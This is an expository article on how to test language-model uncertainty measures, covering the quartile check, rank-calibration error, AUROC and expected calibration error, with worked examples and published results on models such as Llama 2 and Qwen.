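# Testing uncertainty estimates for prompts by comparing response quality across uncertainty quartiles

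## How the quartile check works

The quartile check tests uncertainty measures for language models. An uncertainty measure assigns a number to each prompt, or to each prompt and response together, and a higher number means the model is less certain. To run the check, a researcher sorts prompts by that number, divides the sorted list into four equal groups, and compares the average quality of the model's responses across the groups. The measure passes if quality falls steadily from the most certain group to the least certain.

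People use the quartile check because they want to act on an uncertainty measure and have little else to test it against. A hospital might want a doctor to read the least certain tenth of a chatbot's draft replies. A company might want to spend its training budget on the prompts its current model handles worst. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, list other uses: declining to answer, sending a response for extra verification, or triggering a search for documents. Nobody knows the true uncertainty of each prompt, so the measure can't be compared with it directly. After reviewing the field, Agnimo and colleagues concluded that it has no universally accepted definition of uncertainty in text generation. They tested 46 measures by relating each one to the quality of the responses, without separately estimating the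 true uncertainty.

Response quality therefore serves as a proxy for true uncertainty, which is standard practice. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a study of how models and people differ in their use of uncertain language, says that uncertainty estimates are usually evaluated by how well they predict correctness. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026), which applies uncertainty measures to automatic grading, gives the reasoning that responses with lower uncertainty should be more accurate.

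### Where the numbers come from

A language model usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs. One natural measure is the entropy of those responses, which Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unknown*, write as

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same response, and it grows as the probability spreads over more of them. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice researchers sample some responses and average their negative log probabilities. Length complicates this. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so long responses tend to have low probabilities and push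 the entropy up. Some versions divide by length to compensate.

Plain entropy also counts two wordings of one answer as two answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy to fix this. The method samples several responses, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group, and takes the entropy over the groups. Two responses share a meaning if each implies the other in the context of the question, as judged by a smaller language model. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the model's answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", plain entropy is still 0.94, but semantic entropy drops to 0.33 because one meaning now has 0.9 of the probability. Both versions need the model's probabilities, which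 commercial providers often withhold. A cruder substitute is to count the distinct meanings among the samples. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) tested this and several other measures for cases where the probabilities are unavailable.

Another approach compares several models. If two separately trained models give high probability to different answers, at least one of them is missing something. A common way to measure this disagreement is to average the models' probability distributions, take the entropy of the average, and subtract the average of their individual entropies. When one model puts all its probability on Paris and the other puts all of it on Lyon, the result is 0.69. When both split evenly between the two cities, the result is 0, because their distributions are identical. Kuhn and colleagues expected an ensemble to improve their method but used a single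 model, because training several large ones often costs too much.

The easiest way to get an uncertainty estimate is to ask the model. It can state its confidence as a probability or with a phrase such as "very likely", and the uncertainty is one minus that confidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, warn that the answer depends heavily on how the request is worded. Some researchers therefore train models for the task. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), the model receives its own earlier answer and must state how uncertain it is.

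### Scores for prompts and scores for responses

Semantic entropy is a property of the prompt. It is estimated from a batch of responses and describes their overall spread, whereas a response's own probability describes only that response. Lin and colleagues write $U(x)$ for uncertainty about a prompt and $C(x,y)$ for confidence in a particular response. They compare uncertainty to the variance of a bell curve, which describes the whole distribution, and confidence to one value's distance from the mean.

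The model that answers Paris with probability 0.9 and London with probability 0.1 has a semantic entropy of 0.33 whichever answer it gives, so semantic entropy can't be used to distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The negative log probability of the answer can, because it is 0.11 for Paris and 2.30 for London. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found confidence a more reliable guide than $U(x)$ to whether a given response was correct, and they criticised earlier work for using $U(x)$ for this purpose.

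An advantage of scoring the prompt, though, is that some scores are available before the model answers. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), the model is given only the question and must reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it can answer accurately. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the opening of a response, or the prompt alone, is enough to predict the uncertainty estimated from the full response.

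*TokUR* (2025) proves that, under its definitions, uncertainty computed from one response is an unbiased estimator of the prompt's uncertainty, meaning that its average over many responses approaches the prompt's value. The estimate from any single response can still be far off. A quartile check on these single-response scores sorts responses, so its result applies only loosely to prompts.

### The steps

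With a measure chosen, the check runs as follows.

1. Collect $n$ prompts that resemble those on which the measure will be used.
2. Compute the uncertainty $u_i$ of each prompt.
3. Sort the prompts from lowest to highest uncertainty and cut the list at the quartiles, the three points that leave 25%, 50% and 75% of the prompts below them. Q1 is the least uncertain quarter and Q4 the most uncertain.
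4. Generate a response to each prompt and give it a quality score $q_i$. If the measure scores particular responses, grade those same responses.
5. Average the quality scores within each group, which gives $\bar q_1, \bar q_2, \bar q_3$ and $\bar q_4$.
6. Compare the averages. The measure passes if $\bar q_1 \ge \bar q_2 \ge \bar q_3 \ge \bar q_4$.

Statisticians call a sequence like the one in the last step monotone, meaning it moves in only one direction. Here it means quality never rises as uncertainty rises.

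The quality score in step 4 can come from a reference answer, a human rater, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades responses. The definition of quality depends on the task. In one of the tasks Agnimo and colleagues used, a response scores 0 if human annotators marked any part of it as unsupported by the supplied documents, even if that part is true. In another, the prompt asks about something that does not exist, and the response scores 1 if the model doesn't answer as if it existed. A third task grades long answers on a continuous scale. The check works with all of these because any numerical score can be averaged. Many other evaluations first convert a continuous score into right or wrong. Huang and colleagues describe this step as part of the usual workflow but would prefer to drop it.

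The check uses only the order of the uncertainty values. Doubling every $u_i$, or taking logarithms when all the values are positive, leaves every prompt in the same group. Researchers can therefore compare measures with very different scales. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, semantic entropy went above 100, while some other measures cannot exceed 1. The drawback is that the check ignores how large the values are.

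Some published tests resemble the quartile check but compute something else. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), which uses uncertainty to decide when a model should look up documents, starts with the most certain 10% of questions and adds less certain ones until all are included. Answer quality declines gradually on all five of its datasets. But each measurement averages over all the questions included so far, which can hide a reversal. If the four quarters had accuracies of 90%, 60%, 70% and 50%, the running averages would be 90%, 75%, 73% and 68%, falling at every step even though the third quarter did better than the second.

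### What to settle in advance

Researchers who make choices after seeing the results can get the check to pass in many ways, most easily by changing the number of groups. Suppose the quarters average 80, 60, 65 and 40. The check fails because the third average is higher than the second, but splitting the same list into halves gives averages of 70 and 52.5, which pass. Using four groups is only a convention, so researchers should record the number before computing any averages.

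The grading method can also change the outcome. Huang and colleagues compared uncertainty measures on a large set of trivia questions, though without using quartiles. They counted an answer as correct if its overlap with a reference text passed a cutoff. Negative log probability looked worse than the other measures when the cutoff was below 0.2 and best when it was above 0.8. Averaging the raw scores avoids the need for a cutoff, but someone still has to decide how to score the answers.

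The result also depends on the prompts and the model. Agnimo and colleagues ran their 46 measures on every combination of four tasks and three models, and the ranking of the measures varied substantially between combinations. A pass therefore holds only for the combination tested. The researcher should also fix a rule for ties. A count of distinct meanings among ten samples has at most ten possible values, and if 40% of the prompts score 1, the line between Q1 and Q2 separates prompts with the same score. Finally, the researcher must state which end of the scale should correspond to better responses. A recent example suggests that this needs to be written down.

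### A published example

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, study how to shorten the long step-by-step reasoning that many models write before a final answer. Along the way they test a score called TokenProbe. For each token $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens, let $\ell_t$ be its log probability, and let $\bar\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ be the mean and standard deviation of those values over the response. Then

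$$\text{NormLP}_t = \frac{\ell_t - \bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{TokenProbe} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[\text{NormLP}_t > 0],$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so TokenProbe is simply the share of tokens whose log probability is above the response's own average. A value of 0.77 means that 77% of the tokens are above average while a minority of much less probable ones drags the average down. Adding the same amount to every log probability would leave the score unchanged. It reflects the pattern of confidence within a response, and the overall level drops out.

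The researchers sorted 1,288 responses from Qwen-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, by TokenProbe into four equal groups of 322. The number of responses matches the total number of problems in their four mathematics benchmarks (30, 83, 500 and 675), which implies one response per problem. A higher TokenProbe means lower uncertainty, so their Q1 is the most uncertain quarter. The last column translates their quartiles into levels of uncertainty.

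| Quarter in the paper | TokenProbe range | Mean TokenProbe | Accuracy | Quarter by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.690 to 0.756 | 0.736 | 61.5% | Q4 |
| Q2 | 0.756 to 0.781 | 0.770 | 78.3% | Q3 |
| Q3 | 0.781 to 0.804 | 0.791 | 87.0% | Q2 |
| Q4 | 0.804 to 0.869 | 0.820 | 92.9% | Q1 |

Accuracy rises at every step, by 16.8 points, then 8.7, then 5.9, but average response length falls by more than half over the same rows, which could explain some of the increase. Accuracy also rises at every step for three other models, though their results are not equally convincing. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy is 39.1%, 67.7%, 71.4% and 72.7%, so most of the difference is between the lowest quarter and the rest, and the final step is only four more correct answers out of 322.

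Zeng and colleagues sorted responses rather than problems. Their table supports the claim that, among responses Qwen-4B has already written, those with a higher TokenProbe are more often right. It does not show that TokenProbe could identify difficult problems in advance, because the score can't be computed until the response is complete. A second response to the same problem might also fall in a different quartile.

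The paper also shows why the settings need to be recorded. The four accuracies in the table average 79.9%, but another table in the paper lists 916 correct answers out of 1,288 from Qwen-4B, or 71.1%. Presumably the two tables come from different runs or different limits on response length. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the limit for a larger Qwen model from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 46.5%, while average TokenProbe barely changed, from 0.780 to 0.782.

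Whether a higher TokenProbe went with right or wrong responses depended on training. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen models on shortened reasoning written by other models, producing four new versions. In all four, the wrong responses had the higher TokenProbe, and the correlation between the score and correctness fell from 0.31 and 0.25 in the original models to between −0.40 and −0.53. Many of the wrong responses repeated the same text for thousands of tokens, and repeated text is highly predictable to the model that produces it. Someone who waited to see the data before choosing which end of the score counted as good could easily have reported a success both before and after the fine-tuning.

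### Three claims that the check may have to support

People cite a steady fall in quality across the uncertainty quartiles as evidence for claims of quite different strength. The weakest claim is that the measure carries some information about quality. A clear gap between the lowest and highest quartiles is enough to support it, and the quartiles in between hardly matter. The Qwen-4B table supports this claim for TokenProbe on the problems and model tested.

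A stronger claim is that a prompt with higher uncertainty never has higher expected quality than one with lower uncertainty, a property Huang and colleagues call rank-calibration. This property covers every level of the measure, whereas the quartile check compares only four averages, so a measure can pass the check even if its ordering within each quartile is worthless. For example, randomly shuffling the 322 responses within each quarter of the Qwen-4B table would leave every accuracy in it unchanged.

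The quartile check cannot show whether a measure is calibrated, because it uses only the order of the scores. A measure is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. Zeng and colleagues never present TokenProbe scores as probabilities, but anyone who read them that way would expect 73.6% accuracy in the lowest quarter, where it was 61.5%, and 82.0% in the highest, where it was 92.9%.

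Uncertainty measures that rank responses about equally well can differ widely in calibration. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) compares measures on Qwen3-4B. On one benchmark, the probability of the whole response had an AUROC of 84.7%, and a length-adjusted version had an AUROC of 82.1%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong response has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. The two measures' expected calibration errors, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, were 21.7 and 60.3 percentage points, respectively.

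## Measuring how steadily quality falls

The four averages in a quartile check are rough estimates of a curve. For each level of uncertainty $u$, the curve gives the expected quality of the responses:

$$\text{reg}(u) = \mathbb{E}[\,q \mid U = u\,],$$

where $U$ is the uncertainty of a randomly chosen prompt and $q$ is the quality score of a response to it. The name is short for "regression function", the statistical term for the average of one quantity at each value of another. Suppose half of the prompts with an uncertainty of 0.3 get perfect answers, scored 1, and the other half get worthless ones, scored 0. Then reg(0.3) is 0.5, even though no single prompt has a quality of 0.5.

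Each quartile mean averages this curve over a quarter of the prompts, so if the curve falls everywhere, the four means fall too, apart from sampling error. But the means can also fall when the curve rises within a quarter. Rank-calibration covers the whole curve, and Huang and colleagues also proposed a number for how far an uncertainty measure falls short of rank-calibration.

### Rank-calibration

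An uncertainty measure is rank-calibrated if reg(u) falls throughout its range. Huang and colleagues write this as an equation that must hold for every $u$:

$$P(U \le u) = P(\text{reg}(U) \ge \text{reg}(u)).$$

The left side is the share of prompts with an uncertainty of $u$ or less. The right side is the share of prompts whose expected quality is at least reg(u). If the curve falls throughout, these are the same prompts, so a prompt among the 10% least uncertain also has an expected quality in the top 10%. The requirement concerns only how prompts are ranked, but for answers that are simply right or wrong, it also guarantees that the measure can be rescaled to be calibrated.

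The rank-calibration error, or RCE, is the average violation of that equation:

$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_{U}\Big[\,\big|\,P_{U'}(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)) - P_{U'}(U' \le U)\,\big|\,\Big],$$

where $U'$ is the uncertainty of a second prompt, chosen independently. In words: pick a prompt, find its rank by uncertainty and its rank by expected quality, express both as shares between 0 and 1, and take the gap. RCE is the average gap over all prompts.

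A rank-calibrated measure has an RCE of 0. If the scores are continuous, a measure that orders the prompts exactly backwards has an RCE of 1/2, and so does one with a flat curve. On a flat curve every prompt ties with every other, so the quality share is always 1 while the uncertainty share averages 1/2. The quartile check is more lenient, since four identical averages would pass.

### Estimating the error from data

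Nobody knows the true curve, so Huang and colleagues estimate it with bins. They sort the responses by uncertainty, cut the list into $B$ bins of equal size, and compute the mean quality $\bar q_b$ and mean uncertainty $\bar u_b$ of each bin. The estimate is then

$$\widehat{\text{RCE}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left|\,\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b'\ne b}\mathbb{1}[\bar q_{b'} \ge \bar q_b] \;-\; \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b'\ne b}\mathbb{1}[\bar u_{b'} \le \bar u_b]\,\right|.$$

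For each bin, this measure compares the share of other bins with equal or better quality to the share with equal or lower uncertainty. For example, four bins might have mean qualities of 0.80, 0.70, 0.74 and 0.55.

| Bin | Mean quality | Share of other bins with equal or lower uncertainty | Share of other bins with equal or better quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | 0.70 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
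| Q3 | 0.74 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Q4 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average of the four gaps is 1/6. Multiplying an RCE by $B-1$ gives the average number of places by which a bin is out of order. The result here is half a place, because two of the four bins are each one place out of order.

RCE does not depend on the size of a reversal or on how far quality falls. If Q3 had a mean quality of 0.701 or 0.799, the RCE would still be 1/6. The four-bin RCE is 0 whenever mean quality drops at every step, as it did for both of the models from Zeng and colleagues described earlier. Quality fell in clear steps for one model but mostly in a single step for the other, so RCE needs to be read alongside the quartile averages.

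When an uncertainty measure carries no information about quality, the curve is flat apart from sampling error, which puts the bins in a random order. The expected RCE of a random order is $(B+1)/(3B)$, which is 0.42 for four bins, 0.37 for ten and 0.35 for twenty. So a value of about a third usually means that the measure is uninformative, and a value near a half often means that its order is backwards.

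Results from Agnimo and colleagues, who used ten bins, fit this reading. On short factual questions, a measure based on asking the model whether its own answer is true had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, and an RCE of 0.33. On questions about things that do not exist, a measure based on how little the sampled responses overlap in wording had an RCE of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.30, which means the responses it rated more uncertain tended to be better.

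### Indication diagrams

Huang and colleagues also plot the gaps in a chart they call an indication diagram. The horizontal axis is the percentile of uncertainty, the vertical axis is the percentile of expected quality, and each bar represents one bin. For a rank-calibrated measure, the tops of the bars follow a straight line from the top left corner to the bottom right.

In the four-bin example, the bars have heights of 1, 1/3, 2/3 and 0, while the line passes through 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The Q2 bar falls below the line because those prompts rank second for certainty but only third for quality, so the measure understates their uncertainty. It overstates uncertainty for the Q3 prompts, whose bar rises above the line.

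The diagram shows where a measure goes wrong, which a single number can't. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, negative log probability had an RCE of 0.038. Eccentricity, which maps sampled responses by similarity and measures how widely they scatter, had an RCE of 0.151. Its diagram shows that much of the problem is above the 75th percentile, where eccentricity assigns high uncertainty to good answers.

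Ties may be part of the reason. Huang and colleagues list about fifty questions with their uncertainty percentiles, and more than forty have the same eccentricity percentile, 0.999. In a dataset of 11,322 questions, that can only happen if many questions have equal scores. Many of the answers in this tied group are correct, and eccentricity cannot separate them from the wrong ones.

### Why AUROC was not enough

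AUROC, the most common alternative, needs a cutoff between right and wrong whenever the quality score is continuous. The trivia results described earlier showed that moving the cutoff can change which measure looks best, and Huang and colleagues found the problem worse for open-ended tasks. On trivia, most scores are close to 0 or 1, so many cutoffs produce similar labels. Scores for writing scientific paper titles are more spread out, so moving the cutoff relabels many responses.

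Agnimo and colleagues found the same problem in long factual answers, which they grade by the number and share of claims that Wikipedia supports. For the larger of their two Llama models, the probability of the response had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy when the cutoff was 0.5 (0.589 against 0.577). With a cutoff of 0.7, semantic entropy had a much higher AUROC (0.678 against 0.566), but only 26 of the 1,999 responses reached that cutoff, so this comparison depends on very few good answers. No responses reached 0.9, so AUROC could not be computed for that cutoff.

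Expected calibration error also requires scores between 0 and 1, which rules out measures such as semantic entropy. RCE and the quartile check work with scores on any scale.

Huang and colleagues also wanted to separate the quality of an uncertainty measure from the quality of the model. Some evaluations discard the most uncertain responses and average the quality of the rest. If nearly all of a model's responses score above 0.9, every uncertainty measure, even a random one, does well on such a test. RCE avoids this because it compares bins only with each other. But when all responses are about equally good, the order of the bins depends mostly on noise.

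### The 2024 comparison

Huang and colleagues tested six measures on GPT-3.5-turbo and two 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of them tuned for chat. All three models are now several generations old. The tests used 11,322 questions from TriviaQA, 3,600 from Natural Questions, and 10,570 from SQuAD. People had typed the Natural Questions entries into Google, and each SQuAD question came with a passage containing the answer. GPT-3.5-turbo also wrote titles for 1,000 papers about COVID-19. The researchers used 20 bins and repeated each calculation on 20 bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the same data, to see how much the results varied.

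The table gives some of the RCEs for the chat version of Llama 2. The quality score is Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. "Pairwise disagreement" is the average difference in meaning across all pairs of sampled responses.

| Dataset | Pairwise disagreement | Negative log probability | Semantic entropy | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.035 | 0.211 | 0.069 | 0.227 |
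| SQuAD | 0.179 | 0.053 | 0.210 | 0.304 |
| TriviaQA | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.204 |

Pairwise disagreement is far better than negative log probability on Natural Questions and far worse on SQuAD. With 20 bins, an RCE of 0.211 means that the average bin is about four places out of order, while 0.035 means less than one place. On TriviaQA the two are nearly equal. Negative log probability is slightly better when quality is scored with Rouge-L, and pairwise disagreement is slightly better with METEOR, another overlap score (0.035 against 0.049). On SQuAD, pairwise disagreement is still much worse with METEOR (0.292 against 0.064).

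A measure's RCE also depends on the model. On TriviaQA, at a lower sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the responses are), negative log probability had an RCE of 0.206 for the original Llama 2 and 0.024 for the chat version. For GPT-3.5-turbo, temperature changed the ranking of the measures below first place. As it rose from 0.5 to 1.5, the RCE of semantic entropy increased from 0.050 to 0.104, while that of pairwise disagreement fell from 0.210 to 0.059. Negative log probability stayed close to 0.04 and remained the best of the six.

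Two TriviaQA questions show what a difference in RCE can look like. Asked what NASA had announced detecting on Mars, GPT-3.5-turbo answered "Possible signs of life", but the correct answer was flowing water. Asked which singer had hits with two particular songs, it correctly named Roberta Flack. Negative log probability put the wrong answer at the 93rd percentile of uncertainty and the right one at the 5th. Semantic entropy put the wrong answer at the 81st percentile and the right one at the 86th. Two questions that the researchers chose as illustrations prove nothing by themselves, but negative log probability also had the lower RCE on the whole dataset.

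Asking GPT-3.5-turbo for its confidence worked badly. On Natural Questions, the RCE was 0.487, well above the 0.35 expected from a random order. The confidence scores could have ranked the responses backwards, or they could have been almost the same every time. If all the bins have equal mean uncertainty, each has an uncertainty share of 1, and the RCE is near 0.5 regardless of quality.

Huang and colleagues conclude that RCE is fairly stable across quality scores, but one piece of their evidence is mistaken. They cite four similar values for negative log probability on TriviaQA, between 0.037 and 0.065, but their full results list these under SQuAD. The TriviaQA values are 0.038 or 0.039 with three of the quality scores and 0.146 with METEOR, where pairwise disagreement performs better than negative log probability. RCE removes the need for a cutoff, but the choice of quality score can still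 affect which uncertainty measure performs best.

### The same test on 46 measures

Agnimo and colleagues published a much larger comparison in May 2026, with ten bins and 1,000 bootstrap samples. They tested three models from 2023, two versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral 7B. They needed responses that people had already checked for unsupported statements, and the dataset they used has these annotations only for a fixed set of older models.

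The next table shows four of the 46 measures, with each RCE averaged over the three models. Contradiction between samples is a version of pairwise disagreement that counts only outright contradictions. Claim-conditioned probability is based on whether the other words the model might have used would have changed the meaning of the claim.

| Measure | Faithfulness to documents | Short factual answers | Long factual answers | Things that do not exist |
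|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Contradiction between samples | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

Contradiction between samples had the lowest RCE of any measure on long factual answers. On faithfulness to documents, it ranked responses in nearly the reverse of the correct order, and its AUROC of 0.38 is consistent with that. A company that validated this measure on long answers and then used it to find summaries that misstate their sources would send the wrong summaries for review.

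The averages also hide large differences between models. The 0.16 for response probability on faithfulness averages 0.06 for Mistral, 0.12 for the larger Llama and 0.30 (close to chance) for the smaller one. Even so, the task mattered more than the model. Agnimo and colleagues ranked all the measures by AUROC and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement was only 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks for the same model, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task.

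RCE and AUROC mostly ranked the measures alike. Across the twelve combinations of task and model, the correlation between the two rankings had an absolute value between 0.72 and 0.96, and it was below 0.89 in only two cases, both on short factual answers. In one of those, most of the 46 measures had RCEs between 0.05 and 0.12 with bootstrap standard deviations of about 0.02 to 0.04, so their exact order means little. RCE therefore seldom changes the choice of measure when answers are clearly right or wrong. It is more useful for continuous quality scores and for finding bends in the curve.

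The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists RCE for that first use, alongside the usual calibration measures. *Assessing Monotone Dependence* (2025) compares RCE with CMA and CID, two measures of monotone association from general statistics that, like RCE, need no cutoff and accept any scale. It reports CMA for 180 combinations of uncertainty measure, quality score, model and question source. CMA and CID both equal 1/2 under random assignment, so a useless uncertainty measure is easier to recognise than with RCE, whose chance level depends on the number of bins.

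### What four groups can hide

Suppose that Q3 has a mean quality of 0.60. In Q4, most of the prompts, amounting to 20% of the whole set, have a quality of 0.40, but the most uncertain 5% of the whole set have a quality of 0.80. The mean of Q4 is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.40 + 5 \times 0.80}{25} = 0.48.$$

This is below 0.60, so the check passes, even though the prompts with the highest uncertainty get some of the best responses. A batch of open-ended requests could cause this. If people ask for a cat name, the model will suggest many different names, and nearly all of them will be fine.

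The hidden rise matters because people usually act on the extreme end of the scale. If quality is the share of good replies, a doctor who reads the least certain 5% of a chatbot's draft replies will find that four in five are already good. Reading the least certain 10% isn't much better, since half of those drafts have a quality of 0.80 and half 0.40, averaging 0.60, which is no worse than Q3. The doctor never sees the drafts that most need attention, which are just below the cutoff.

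Twenty bins would isolate the final 5%, but the RCE could still be low. Suppose only the five bins in Q1 have a quality above 0.80, and quality falls from each bin to the next until the last one. The last bin then belongs in sixth place, 14 places from where it is, and each of the 14 bins it should precede is one place out. The RCE is 28/380, or 0.07, about the same as semantic entropy's on Natural Questions in the 2024 comparison. Because the RCE averages over all the bins, a serious failure in one of them has little effect on it, but an indication diagram would show that failure as a tall bar at the far right.

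A quartile's mean can also hide poor responses among the prompts with the lowest uncertainty. Suppose the 2% of all prompts with the lowest uncertainty have a quality of only 0.20, while the rest of Q1 has a quality of 0.90. The mean of Q1 is still 0.84, so the test would pass if the mean of Q2 were 0.80. The repetitive responses described earlier may be one cause of such errors.

### How many groups to use

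Using more bins shows the curve in more detail but makes each bin's mean less precise. If a share $p$ of the responses is right, the mean of a bin with $m$ responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. With 1,000 prompts and 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.03 for four bins of 250 and 0.065 for twenty bins of 50.

Narrower bins also have averages that are closer together. Suppose accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% for the most certain prompt to 50% for the least certain. Neighbouring quartiles then differ by 10 points, and the chance that sampling error reverses a given pair is less than 1%. With twenty bins, neighbours differ by only 2 points, and the chance rises to about 40%. Even a perfectly rank-calibrated measure would almost never show a fall at all 19 steps. Requiring quality to fall at every step therefore only makes sense for a few large groups, whereas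 RCE can tolerate small reversals among many bins.

Noise still raises the RCE of a good measure, because it can only disturb an order that is already correct. Huang and colleagues recomputed their TriviaQA results for GPT-3.5-turbo with a fifth of the data, leaving about 113 responses per bin instead of 566. The RCE of negative log probability rose from 0.038 to 0.061, and that of semantic entropy from 0.059 to 0.098. The order of the six measures stayed the same, apart from one tie. RCEs are therefore not directly comparable across datasets of different sizes or across different numbers of bins. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not thoroughly analyse their estimate's statistical behaviour.

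Calibration measures also require a choice of bin width. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, because wide bins blur the curve and narrow ones make it noisy. Bins can be concentrated where most predictions fall, which happens automatically when each bin holds the same number of predictions. This is sensible for an overall average, but it gives no extra detail at the extremes, where people tend to act.

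A practical compromise is to plan in advance to keep the four quartiles and also split Q1 and Q4 into groups that each contain 5% of the prompts. In the example above, with 1,000 prompts, the final group would contain only 50, but its quality of 0.80 would exceed the 0.40 in the rest of Q4 by about six standard errors. If the final group were better by only 0.05, the researcher would need roughly 10,000 prompts for the difference to reach two standard errors.

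## Why correct ordering does not establish calibration

Anyone who acts on a stated probability needs more than a correct ordering. Suppose a hospital sends out a chatbot's replies without review whenever the chatbot states at least 95% confidence, counting on at least 95% of those replies being right. A test of the ordering can show that they are better than the less confident replies, but a third of them could still be wrong.

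### Measuring calibration

Let $A$ be 1 if a response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $C$ be its stated confidence, a number between 0 and 1. The confidence is calibrated if

$$P(A = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

for every value $c$ that occurs. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance from this ideal:

$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|P(A = 1 \mid C) - C|\,\big].$$

Researchers usually estimate calibration error by sorting the responses into bins by confidence and taking the gap between each bin's accuracy and its mean confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of responses. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence, so the points for a calibrated measure lie on the diagonal. Berta, Bach and Jordan explain in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression*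 (2023) that weather forecasters could often do without bins because their forecasts came in steps of 10% and many days shared the same forecast.

A bin can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose half the responses in a bin have a confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.65, while the other half have a confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.95. Both halves are off by 10 points, but the bin's mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.80, so the gap is zero. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration in 30 open models with ECE-sweep, a method designed to reduce this problem. ECE-sweep keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises with confidence from each bin to the next. In the example above, it would split the bin in two and find both errors.

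### Why entropy has no ECE of its own

A semantic entropy of 0.33 implies no particular success rate, so no observed success rate could contradict it. This is why *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* describes entropy scores as good at ranking but uncalibrated. A variance across samples doesn't imply a success rate either, although researchers can test a different kind of calibration by comparing a predicted variance with the actual spread of the scores.

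Researchers must convert uncertainty scores before they can calculate an expected calibration error (ECE). *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses a monotonic normalisation, which maps the scores to between 0 and 1 without reversing their order. The resulting ECE depends on the conversion as well as the uncertainty measure. For example, three equally large groups of prompts might have entropies of 0, 0.33 and 0.94 and accuracies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. The formula $e^{-u}$ gives confidences of 1, 0.72 and 0.39, and the ECE is 0.04. Another conversion, which keeps the prompts in the same order, divides each entropy by $\ln 10$, the highest value possible with ten samples, and subtracts the result from 1. It gives confidences of 1, 0.86 and 0.59, and the ECE is 0.15.

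Some researchers therefore test only the ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC instead of ECE because confidence signals can be in the right order but on the wrong scale. This is reasonable for comparing rankings, but it does not test calibration. According to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), most earlier work on semantic uncertainty did not test calibration either.

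### A perfect order with the wrong probabilities

Suppose a model states one of four confidences, each for a quarter of the prompts.

| Group | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Q2 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Q3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Q4 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Accuracy falls by 10 points at every step, so the measure passes the quartile check and its RCE is 0, but its ECE is 0.31. The hospital with the 95% rule would send out every reply in Q1, Q2 and Q3. It would expect 3% of those replies to be wrong, but 30% would be.

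An indication diagram of these results would look perfect, because both of its axes show percentiles. In a reliability diagram, all four points would be far below the diagonal. A common version of the reliability diagram uses ten bins of equal width. All four groups would then fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1, and the diagram would show a single point, so readers could not see that the ordering is good. The ECE would still be 0.31, because all the errors are in the same direction.

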